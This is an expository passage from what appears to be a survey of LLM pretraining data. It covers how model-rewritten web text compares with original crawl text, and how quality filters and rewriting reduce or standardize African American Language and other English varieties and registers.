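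Better scores on question-heavy tests could come from the format of the training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this problem by measuring loss on 15 collections of text, few of which look like a quiz. The collections include books, subtitles, patents and scientific papers.

The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The original text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl. Mistral-7B rewrote pages from the same crawl, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbooks, using a page only as a source of ideas for an outline.

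Rewritten text alone was no better than the unfiltered crawl, and the fitted curves predict that it falls behind as models get larger. Textbooks alone were clearly worse. But with a large data budget, a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds crawl text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than the crawl alone. That speedup is relative to unfiltered text, which well-filtered text would also beat.

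The best share of rewrites depended on the style and the scale. Kang and colleagues searched for it with models of 200 million to 1 billion parameters and 1 to 50 billion training tokens:

| Kind of model-written text | Best share in small runs | Best share in larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia style | about 30% | about 30% |
| Questions and answers | about 50% | about 30% |
| Textbooks | under 5% | higher, but below the other two |

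The 30% figure is approximate. The shares listed for this search jump from 20% to 50%, so the best value could lie anywhere in between. In the main experiments, 33% and 67% gave similar results, though 67% did slightly better with more data and slightly worse with larger models.

These results count against two of the explanations. The rewrites and the originals came from the same crawl, so all the web pages behind the mixture were also available to a model trained on the crawl alone. Extra content from discarded pages therefore can't explain the speedup. If the rewriting model's knowledge were the main cause, the textbooks should have done best, because they depend on it most.

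The remaining explanation is the text's form, which covers more than how closely it resembles a test. A clean version of a page may be easier to learn from, as long as the model also sees enough ordinary text to predict ordinary text well.

The rewriting also sometimes introduced errors. One of the paper's samples starts from a product page for a Porsche cooler that "bolts in stock location". The question-and-answer version includes a question about where "the bolts for the cooler" will go, mistaking the verb "bolts" for a noun. It also compares the standard part with itself, giving it 100% more cooling area.

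### Where the results disagree

Kang and colleagues got the best results with about 30% rewritten text, while Niklaus and colleagues got them with 60% to 80%. Much of the gap probably comes from how they measured results. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict text such as books and subtitles, which takes practice with ordinary prose. The tests Niklaus and colleagues used included answering questions about a passage, which benefits from question-like text. FinePhrase also mixed its rewrites with a narrow selection of educational pages, to which a different kind of text can add more than it could to a varied crawl.

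The measure can also explain the disagreement about training on rewrites alone. FinePhrase's math problems scored 15.2 without any original text, well above DCLM and the high-scoring FineWeb pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result in German. Qwen3-8B rewrote pages with low educational scores as textbooks or blog posts, and a model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on higher-scoring originals. But all four FinePhrase formats did better when mixed with original text, which helped most on tests of ordinary language and common sense.

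The studies put the useful size of a rewriting model at 1 billion parameters (FinePhrase), 3 billion (BeyondWeb) and 8 billion (Kang and colleagues). These sizes may differ because the studies used different model families and prompts. For example, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma may follow instructions better than a Llama of the same size. All three found that very large models aren't needed. Kang and colleagues found that Wikipedia-style rewrites from a 70-billion-parameter Llama were worse than those from the 8-billion-parameter version.

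The findings on source quality are harder to reconcile. FinePhrase and BeyondWeb both found slightly larger gains from rewriting better pages. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Adding question-and-answer rewrites to the original text raised scores by 1.6 points with CulturaX, a lightly filtered web dataset, and by 1.7 with C4, but lowered them by 0.1 with FineWeb-Edu.

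Two differences in design could explain this. When Pieler and colleagues changed the source of the rewrites, they also changed the original text, so a model trained on FineWeb-Edu started from better data and had less to gain from rewriting. And they didn't test on SQuAD, which accounted for half of the FAQ format's gain in FinePhrase.

### How much the discarded text contributes

The clearest evidence comes from BeyondWeb, where rewriting pages already in the training data improved results by 3.7 points and rewriting new, lower-scoring pages improved them by 3.1. If the content of the new pages had added much that the tests could detect, rewriting them should have produced the larger gain. So most of the gain in these experiments, and possibly nearly all of it, comes from the rewriting, not the discarded text.

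The gain from rewriting need not come from the rewriting model's knowledge. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a writing model that had learned only from the same data as the model they wanted to improve. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a sample of DCLM, then used pairs of similar documents from the sample to teach it to write a new document related to a given one. Training on the originals and the new documents worked better than repeating the originals 20 times, and closed a significant part of the gap to a model trained on 20 times as much original text. They used no discarded pages, so a developer can get more out of good text without recovering any.

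The rewriting model's knowledge may still matter for some formats. Yu and Xiong had a 30-billion-parameter model write questions and answers from high-scoring pages. This helped with world knowledge and reading comprehension but gave a lower CORE score than RePro's faithful rewrites. They suspect that much of the gain came from what the large model knew.

Some evidence suggests that the content of low-scoring pages survives rewriting. Low-scoring FineWeb text is better training data than high-scoring text for HellaSwag and for PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. This advantage partly carries over to the rewrites. The model trained with tutorials from low-scoring pages scored 8.1 on HellaSwag and 6.8 on PIQA. When Gemma's 1-billion-parameter version rewrote high-scoring pages, none of the twelve prompts led to scores above 7.7 on HellaSwag or 6.2 on PIQA. The two sets of tutorials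 had the same prompt, rewriting model and accompanying original text, so the difference between them must come from the source pages, which must have supplied at least their everyday topics.

But rewriting only the high-scoring pages and keeping the low-scoring ones in their original form gave even higher scores on both tests, 8.8 and 7.2. Rewriting seems to have removed some of what made the low-scoring pages useful for common sense.

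The discarded pages could contribute more in a longer training run. BeyondWeb's comparison repeated its good text only twice, and a developer who has already rewritten the same good pages many times would presumably gain more from new ones. The benchmarks also cover widely known facts, which appear on many high-scoring pages. A better test of recovery, which none of these studies includes, would use questions about facts that appear only on discarded pages and compare a model trained on the rewrites with one trained without those pages in any form.

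## African American Language and web registers in filtered corpora

Most benchmarks for comparing pretraining datasets use questions in standard English, so they can't measure how filtering affects other varieties. Several audits examine the datasets themselves. The most thorough concerns African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use.

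In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public datasets for African American Language (AAL), asked native speakers to judge the results, and tested how 16 automated filters score AAL. They compared AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and typical of Wikipedia.

### Finding AAL pages

Web pages carry no dialect label, so Deas and colleagues used a classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). The classifier learned which words go with which demographic group from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. For any text, it estimates the probability of African American, Hispanic, white and other English. Deas and colleagues counted a page as AAL if African American English had the highest probability.

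Three annotators, all native AAL speakers who have studied linguistics or computational linguistics, then checked a sample of 1,054 texts from C4. They mostly agreed with each other about which texts had AAL features (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they often disagreed with the classifier.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Pages in C4 | Share with AAL features, per annotators |
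|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier is wrong more often than right, and it is less accurate when it is more confident. Many of its mistakes are lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. This makes sense for a classifier that scores words and not grammar. Prose in any dialect contains many common words, which keep the probability low, while a list of rappers has few of them.

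The annotators saw only pages with a probability of at least 0.5. About 60,000 pages meet that threshold, at most about a fifth of the pages labeled AAL in C4. Nobody checked the rest or counted the AAL pages that the classifier misses. The shares below are therefore shares of pages whose words resemble AAL tweets, and the true figures could be lower or higher.

### How much AAL the datasets contain

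| Dataset | Main filtering | Pages labeled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | light | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | rules | 0.12% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | rules and banned words | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | rules and classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | rules and classifier | 0.0009% |

The AAL share tends to fall as the filtering gets stricter, but the table doesn't show what fraction of AAL pages each filter kept. The datasets come from different crawls, and their builders extracted and deduplicated the text differently, so filtering may not account for all of the 200-fold drop in share from RedPajama-v2 to FineWeb-Edu. The RedPajama-v2 figure is also uncertain. It has a margin of 0.09 percentage points either way, and the counts given with it (684,099 of 176 million pages) work out to 0.39%.

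FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because FineWeb-Edu was filtered from FineWeb. The share of pages counted as AAL is 0.03% in FineWeb and about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu. Some of this drop is probably junk removal. If FineWeb resembles C4, more than half of its pages counted as AAL may contain none, and a good educational classifier should reject pages such as lists of rappers' names.

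AAL is also rare before any strict filter runs. Deas and colleagues call it underrepresented relative to the US population. That is a demanding standard, since English web pages come from all over the world and many AAL speakers presumably write standard English in public. Still, even by the higher figure for RedPajama-v2, only 4 pages in 1,000 are labeled AAL, so relaxing the filters can recover little AAL text.

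### The C4 list of banned words

Comparing C4 with and without its obscenity rule does give a survival rate. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released both versions with *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that the rule removed 42% of the documents labeled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled white-aligned. In Deas and colleagues' counts, pages labeled AAL fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the dataset as a whole lost 7.6% of its pages.

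The list was compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. It includes "sex", "porn" and several slurs, among them one that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Much of what the rule removes is harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into clusters by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

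Long pages are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word. The rule removed 7.6% of C4's documents but 21% of its tokens, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page kept.

The list also affects which people the remaining text mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the list to 2024 crawl sentences that name a person with a Wikidata entry. It removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men.

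The rule only checks for words, but it also changes how often grammatical constructions appear in the AAL that remains. Deas and colleagues ran a second classifier that detects 17 AAL constructions, such as habitual *be* ("he be driving", for something he does regularly) and zero copula ("he at home", with no *is*). All 17 were less frequent after the rule was applied. Zero copula, the most common construction beforehand, declined far more than most, which changed the ranking of the common constructions. Because grammar varies with a speaker's region and class, the team suggests that the rule may exclude some AAL speakers more than others.

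Training a model on C4 would thus expose it to less AAL and to a distorted sample of it. Even the version without the rule doesn't represent AAL accurately. For example, it contains very few plurals without *-s*, which are common in AAL speech. These findings indicate only broad trends, because the grammar classifier wasn't built for web text either.

### Who wrote the AAL-like text

Removing the banned-word list would restore about 166,000 pages labeled AAL. Whether developers should include them depends on their content, and the annotators' other judgments are discouraging.

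The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were probably not by a native speaker. They attributed about 36% of all these texts to something other than a human author. C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, so these are presumably spam and templates, not chatbot output. The other 15% seemed to be by people imitating AAL, and include forum posts that overdo the slang and posts from company accounts, such as one that tells readers to "ball out" by clicking a link.

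Annotators can mistake real AAL for imitation. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people rated 21% of human-written AAL texts as unnatural or probably not human. The true share of imitation in C4 may therefore be well below half, but it is unlikely to be small.

The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes of AAL or its speakers, and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to generate. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the banned-word rule, so the rule does remove some of the text it was meant to remove. A developer who drops the rule would recover both genuine AAL and caricatures of it.

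These two percentages are less reliable than the others. The annotators agreed on stereotypes no more often than expected by chance (−0.02), and on appropriateness only slightly more (0.19). The researchers had left both terms largely undefined because they wanted the annotators' personal views. Three other AAL speakers might give quite different figures.

Text that is inappropriate for a model to generate can still be useful for training, because a model may need to understand sentences that it should never write. Many of the texts that the annotators marked down contain swear words, sometimes with asterisks in them. One such text got the lowest mark for appropriateness but no mark for stereotyping. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, but that preference is no reason to want a chatbot that misreads AAL.

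Hip-hop lyrics are another part of the AAL in C4. About 12% of the pages labeled AAL share a run of eight tokens with a large collection of lyrics, and nearly 15% do in the version without the banned-word rule. The researchers think this method undercounts lyrics, because variant spellings don't match. It could also overcount them, since eight tokens are only about six words and common phrases will match by accident. Lyrics are often real AAL, but they are a performance, and a model whose only AAL training data was rap would learn little about how speakers use AAL in everyday situations, such as asking for help with a tax form.

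### How 16 filters score AAL

The banned-word rule is old and crude, so Deas and colleagues also tested newer filters, including DCLM's classifier, FineWeb-Edu's, a toxicity classifier, a language identifier and several language models that rate quality. They ran each one on RedPajama-v2 pages that the dialect classifier had labeled AAL or white-aligned with a probability of at least 0.8, using equal numbers of each. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the white-aligned pages higher scores on average.

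This result is weaker than it sounds. In C4, the annotators found AAL features in fewer than a third of the pages with a probability that high. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" pages in the test were text such as keyword lists, which a filter should score low. The "AAL" pages were also about a third shorter than the white-aligned pages, and many quality filters favor longer pages. The test measured average scores rather than removal rates, so it doesn't show how many AAL pages any of these filters would discard.

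Oddly, two of the three filters that didn't favor the white-aligned pages use Wikipedia as a model of good text. The keyword lists may explain this too. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on websites whose owners describe themselves. The 10% of pages that a Wikipedia-trained classifier scored highest included 21% of the pages from sites about music and bands. A page full of musicians' names could score higher for the same reason.

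In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues avoided the dialect classifier's worst mistakes by using known sources of AAL: transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets from a research collection, and rap lyrics. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. Length can't explain the low scores for lyrics, which were more than 20 times as long as the tweets.

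The filters favor everyday speech over other kinds of AAL, though it is the scarcest kind on the web because few people post transcripts of their conversations. However, the experiment had no matching transcripts, tweets or lyrics in mainstream English. Country songs might score as low as rap, which would mean the filters penalize lyrics rather than dialect.

Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources deliberately, with AAL speakers involved, rather than relying on a better filter to find good AAL in the crawl. That fits their evidence, but the supply is small, and the transcripts in their test total under a million words.

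### Other Englishes

Concern that filters score some people's English higher than others' predates the current datasets. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, and using *I* or *you* lowered an opinion piece's score by about 5 percentage points.

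Lucy and colleagues extended the question to 10.3 million websites around the world. The Gopher rules removed 31% of the English pages from East Asian sites and 26% of those from Northern European ones. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove the East Asian pages. Subject matter explains part of the gap, because 29% of the East Asian sites are about products and equipment, a topic that most filters score low. But the language identifiers scored Asian pages lowest even after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and some just contain many local names.

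Nearly all the filters in the study favored pages by individuals over pages by organizations, even within the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to favor organizations' more polished pages. The Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'. Business sites tend to have short, repetitive pages with few ordinary sentences, which evidently affects filtering more than an informal tone does.

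A more recent audit, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), counted American and British variants from 1,813 word pairs, such as *-ize* and *-ise* spellings, in six pretraining datasets. American forms made up 73% to 87% of the spelling counts and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary counts. The audit didn't include an unfiltered crawl, so it can't show whether filters add to the imbalance. Wikipedia, which many classifiers use as a model of good text, had the lowest American share of the six, and the two web datasets were only 2 to 4 points above it on spelling. Most of the imbalance probably comes from who writes online.

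None of these audits follows one regional English through a whole cascade. Lucy and colleagues, for example, tested each filter alone.

### Training on one register at a time

Audits show what text filters remove from a dataset, but not what a model loses without that text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) tested this for registers, the varieties of language used in particular situations, such as news, recipes or song lyrics. They used a large web dataset in which a classifier had already labeled every page by register. Their version was deduplicated but had not gone through the usual cleaning rules, which might have affected some registers more than others. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each register, for 100 billion tokens each, and averaged its accuracy on nine common benchmarks. Guessing would give about 31%.

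| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| All registers, as found on the web | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 44.7% |
| Instructions and recipes | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational pages, such as wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
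| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and sales pages | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on the ordinary mixture outscored all but one of the models trained on a single register. Opinion did surprisingly well and news surprisingly badly, though some of the ranking was expected. Each score comes from a single model, so gaps of a point or less mean little. The lowest scores are too far below the rest to be noise, though the lyrics model had only 20 billion tokens of text and had to repeat it five times. Myntti and colleagues don't think repetition explains its score, because the model was already behind during the first pass.

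The team also combined registers in equal parts. A model trained on instructions, descriptions and pages that both instruct and inform scored 46.6%, the same as one trained on FineWeb. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%. Adding narrative as well gave 47.2%, and then adding forums gave 46.4%. Forums took up a sixth of that last mixture and reduced the share of every other register, so the drop doesn't mean that forum text itself does harm.

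A developer could slightly outperform FineWeb on these tests just by choosing which registers to include. The best combination leaves out forums, interviews, lyrics and most news.

### What a filter tuned to benchmarks leaves out

Results varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The model trained on instructions was among the best at completing everyday scenes and at questions about physical objects, but among the worst on MMLU. Training on narrative helped with questions about social situations but hardly at all with difficult science questions. The model trained on informational pages did best on MMLU and science and was mediocre elsewhere. A developer who used nine different tests could therefore get a different ranking of the registers.

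Lyrics could not have done well on any of the nine tests because, as Myntti and colleagues point out, none of them measures anything a model would learn from songs or poems. They don't conclude that such abilities are unnecessary, but a developer who chooses filters by these scores will act as if they were.

News is a larger case, with about 400 billion tokens in the same dataset. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that one standard classifier, DCLM's, learned to treat news and other text outside the question-and-answer format as low-quality because many of its negative examples were well-written web pages. On the nine benchmarks, this bias would look harmless or even useful, but it would look harmful to someone who wanted a model to write or summarize news.

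The same mechanism could remove AAL even if no filter is sensitive to dialect. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the AAL pages in C4 to a known category of website. Most of those pages were on entertainment sites, and many others were on technology sites, a category that includes social media and forums. In the register experiment, lyrics and forum discussions both did worse than the ordinary mixture. A filter that selects explanations over songs and chat will discard much of the AAL on the web, along with other text in those registers.

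It is still unclear whether dialect makes a filter more likely to discard a page, beyond the effect of register. To find out, researchers would have to compare African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English within one register, such as forum posts on the same subject, and have AAL speakers confirm the labels. If register explains the loss, a developer could address it by ranking forum posts only against other forum posts, much as Ai2 ranks pages within topics for Dolma 3. If dialect matters too, AAL posts would still end up near the bottom of that ranking.

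## What rewriting does to dialect and register

Rewriting lets developers use forum posts and other informal pages that classifiers reject, including some in African American Language (AAL), which many papers call African American English. The result can be restoration, which returns both a page's content and its way of speaking to the training data, or laundering, which returns the content in standard English but still counts the page as included. Of REWIRE's rewrites, 81.7% came from low-scoring pages. These could be restoration or laundering, because the figure includes a rewritten forum thread even if none of its original wording survives.

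A rewrite can keep or lose a page's factual claims, the grammar and vocabulary that mark its dialect or register, and its voice, which is the sense of who is talking, to whom, and how sure they are. It can keep all the factual claims and lose everything else, and most checks on rewritten text cover only the factual claims.

Adding rewritten text also reduces how often a model trains on the dialect text already in the dataset. In REWIRE's main experiments, it cut the passes over the original pages from four to two, so the model trained on any African American Language (AAL) in those pages half as often, even though every page stayed in the dataset.

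### A forum post in Wikipedia style

The following post is invented, and so are the rewrites of it below:

> My cousin been had that truck. He be driving it to Memphis on weekends and it don't never overheat. Now it clicking when he turn the key. I told him check the ground wire first, cause that's what it was on mine.

The prompt that Su and colleagues used for low-scoring pages asks for "a diverse paraphrase of the same" in the English of Wikipedia sentences. A careful model might answer:

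> The author's cousin has owned the truck for many years and regularly drives it to Memphis on weekends without the engine overheating. It now makes a clicking sound when the driver turns the key. The author recommends inspecting the ground wire first, since it caused the same problem in the author's own vehicle.

Besides habitual *be*, the post contains remote past *been*, which *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) defines as placing an event, or its start, far in the past.

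| In the post | Meaning | In the careful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| been had | has had for a long time | has owned for many years |
| be driving | drives regularly | regularly drives |
| don't never | never, with emphasis | without |
| it clicking | it is clicking | now makes a clicking sound |
| he turn | he turns | the driver turns |

The rewrite keeps all the facts but none of the five AAL forms. It also replaces a driver passing on a tip to other drivers with an anonymous narrator reporting what "the author" recommends. A model trained on the rewrite can learn about ground wires, but not that "he be driving" and "he is driving" mean different things.

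A careless rewrite would also lose facts. "The author's cousin had a truck and is driving it to Memphis" turns a habit into a single trip and suggests that the cousin no longer owns the truck. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) examined how models turn AAL into mainstream English. The models seemed to handle habitual *be*, *ain't* and double negation correctly. They struggled with forms that look the same in both varieties but differ in meaning, so "been had" is plausibly the riskier phrase in this post.

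Rewriting with NVIDIA's prompt for extracting knowledge from high-scoring pages would remove even more. The prompt lists academic and professional fields and includes an instruction to disregard content without useful facts. The rewrite might keep the detail about the ground wire but would probably drop the mention of the cousin.

### How much rewriting evens out style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured this on real texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. They then compared how much writing complexity varied across the texts before and after polishing.

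Their main table covers 12 combinations of model, prompt and source, with one prompt to rephrase the text and another to fix its syntax and grammar. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, by roughly 20% to 50%, and fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. Variance rose only when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, and that increase was just short of significant. By the team's measure, meaning barely changed, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1.

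Less variation in complexity doesn't show whose style disappeared, but a second experiment comes closer to measuring voice. The team trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their original texts, then ran the same classifiers on rewritten versions. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The last column is the drop in score divided by how far the original score was above chance.

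| Trait | Chance | Originals | Rewrites | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the weak signal about age and between a third and a half of the other signals. After rewriting, the classifiers more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats. Some of the signal may have changed form instead of disappearing, since the classifiers were trained only on originals and might have found new clues if trained on rewrites.

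In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) ran a similar test for traces of a writer's first language. They trained two classifiers to sort abstracts into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On computational linguistics papers from 2015 or earlier, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.125. After GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 rewrote the abstracts, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, with no model classifying its own rewrites.

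Academic English had already become more uniform independently of this experiment. The same classifiers scored 0.62 and 0.60 on unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. But a single rewrite of the older abstracts removed more of the signal than was lost between the two periods.

The result for British English matters most because British writers are native speakers whose usage needs no correction. One classifier recognized 56% of the older British abstracts as British before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. It also labeled other groups' abstracts American much more often after rewriting.

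The design has some weaknesses. Utami and Sasano inferred first languages from names and affiliations, and they had only 50 abstracts per group and period, some of them duplicates. Their three prompts ranged from light proofreading to a full edit for fluency, but they averaged the results, so the scores don't show whether proofreading alone does less damage. On the other hand, published abstracts are already heavily edited, and a forum post has more dialect and informal language that rewriting could remove.

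### Dialect markers before and after rewriting

Neither experiment counted dialect features, and no published study appears to have compared them in pretraining pages before and after rewriting. The comparison would be fairly easy to try, because NVIDIA has released its rewrites and the classifier for 17 AAL constructions that Deas and colleagues ran on C4 could run on both versions of a page.

The closest thing to such a count covers Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) searched emails, social media posts and news articles for 108 markers, such as "kindly", "do the needful" and "discuss about". Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then rewrote the texts to be "more professional" and grammatically correct. The rewrites lost 53% of the markers in the originals, including 72% of politeness markers, 56% of grammatical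 markers and 37% of vocabulary markers.

The paper's headline figure is much lower, at 10%, but it is an average over texts and apparently includes many that had no markers to lose, since the 1,490 texts contain only 624 markers in total. The 53% figure better describes what happens to a dialect feature when a model rewrites a text.

The choice of model made a large difference. Averaged over texts, Mistral-7B erased the most markers (20.5%) and Qwen3-8B the fewest (3.5%). But Mistral-7B stayed closest to the original meaning, and Qwen3-8B strayed furthest from it. A developer who chose a rewriting model for its faithfulness to content could therefore end up with the one that erases the most markers. Maini and colleagues, in *Rephrasing the Web*, and Kang and colleagues each used a version of Mistral-7B.

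These markers provide little information about AAL in particular, and the researchers did not have speakers of the three varieties judge the results. The prompt also asked for professional language, which a pretraining prompt doesn't have to do. But asking for Wikipedia's English also pushes the text toward a similar register.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) examines pretraining text, though not dialect. It measures how well a separate language model predicts original and rewritten text. Rewrites from an untuned model were more predictable and lacked the originals' long tail of unusual text. Rewrites from a model trained with the paper's method, SynPro, were much closer to the originals but did not fully match them.

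That long tail contains junk as well as good writing, so losing some of it may be an improvement. But it probably contains dialect too. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that a dialect's most distinctive words and constructions are often rare in any dataset, and that model collapse removes rare forms.

### How the selection of rewrites favors standard English

Even if a rewriting model sometimes kept a page's dialect, the dialect might not reach the dataset, because REWIRE and RePro both filter the rewrites again. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the tenth of rewrites that most resembled instruction data and popular explanations.

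Suppose a tenth of all rewrites keep the original voice, and 2% of those reach the top tenth, compared with about 11% of the others. Rewrites in the original voice would then make up 10% of all rewrites but only 2% of the top tenth. Such a gap seems realistic, since RePro's programming answer moved from the bottom 5% of pages to the top 3% once it sounded like a textbook.

The truck post would score low because it lacks the phrases of a helpful explanation, even if the classifier doesn't penalize dialect directly. A word pair like "he be" is presumably rare both in instruction data and in the rewrites that served as negative examples, so it would have little effect on the score. DCLM's classifier, which RePro uses for this step, could penalize dialect more because its negative examples are ordinary web pages, some of which contain AAL. These are inferences from how the classifiers work, as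 neither team tested them on dialect.

NVIDIA didn't rank its rewrites of low-scoring pages. In Nemotron-CC, the prompt alone is enough to standardize the language.

### The case for rewriting

Most of these pages would realistically be discarded if they weren't rewritten. A strict filter would remove the truck post, for example, along with its tip about the ground wire. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points in their source pages, so a good method can recover facts reliably. Someone who asks a chatbot about a clicking truck is better off if the tip survives, whatever kind of English it is written in.

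Rewriting also doesn't require deleting the original. NVIDIA has published the low-scoring originals as well as the rewrites, and developers can train on both. They could put the two versions in one document, much as NVIDIA appends question-and-answer pairs to the passages they came from. A model would then train on "he be driving" next to "regularly drives", which might teach it more about AAL than either version alone. Nobody seems to have tested this.

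Some of what rewriting removes is no loss. Much of the apparent African American Language on the web is imitation or caricature, and a plain paraphrase may remove it. Sourati and colleagues say that text with fewer clues about its author is also harder to use for surveillance or discrimination.

Many AAL speakers may also not want a chatbot to write AAL. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students who regularly use AAL to rate chatbot replies in 100 conversations on topics such as healthcare, shopping and schoolwork. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each translated the replies into light, medium and heavy AAL. The students rated the standard English version highest on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role.

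The ratings may partly reflect poorly generated AAL. At the heavy setting, the models respelled words to imitate pronunciation more than three times per turn, and those replies were rated the most offensive. The chatbot was supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most models sounded like a young man. In a spoken version, the eight student raters didn't object to every sign of African American speech. They rated an African American voice reading standard English above a standard American voice reading the same words, and light AAL in the African American voice raised ratings for warmth and similarity to the listener.

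Always using one variety may be the wrong aim. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) describes a survey that offered respondents that option along with a manual switch and automatic matching. Other researchers summarize the evidence as showing that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAL.

### Reading a dialect and writing one

Users who prefer replies in standard English may still type in AAL. A developer can train a model to read AAL and answer in standard English, but only if the training data includes some AAL.

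Current models understand a good deal of African American Language (AAL). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets from AAL into standard English and back. The results stayed very close to the originals on an automatic measure of meaning. Three native speakers judged whether the meaning matched in 2,000 examples and were unanimous on 91% of them. That figure measures agreement among the raters, not the share of correct translations, but the researchers take it as support for the translations.

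Smaller models were less consistent. The researchers had six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of the tweets received different labels in their AAL and standard versions. Some of those differences may come from the translation, but a change of dialect evidently can change the sentiment a model assigns to a tweet. Most of the models that rewrite pretraining text are near the bottom of this size range or below it.

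When writing, all six models preferred to continue an AAL text in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody", was among the strongest triggers of this preference.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) helps explain where this habit comes from. It compares the language model OLMo 2 7B before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. The model matched a user's informal register at a rate of 0.413 before that training, and at 0.009 after the stage that teaches it which answers people prefer. But it hardly reproduced AAL features even before chatbot training, at a rate of 0.022.

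Informality and dialect seem to be lost at different stages of training. Chatbot training removes most of the informality, so a rewriting model without that training might keep more of it. AAL grammar was scarce in the model's output even before chatbot training, as one would expect if the pretraining data contained little AAL. If so, each generation of rewriting makes the problem worse, because the rewrites add standard English to the next rewriting model's training data. However, the models can still produce dialect features when asked, so their default output can be changed.

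### Keeping the register

The most conservative option is to edit a page without rewriting it. An editor that can only delete, like RefineX, would remove an ad below the truck post and leave "He be driving" alone. Light editing has to exclude grammar correction, however. Sourati and colleagues found that a prompt to fix syntax and grammar reduced variation in Reddit stories by about a quarter with all three models, and a grammar corrector that treats standard English as the norm will mark every AAL form in the post as an error.

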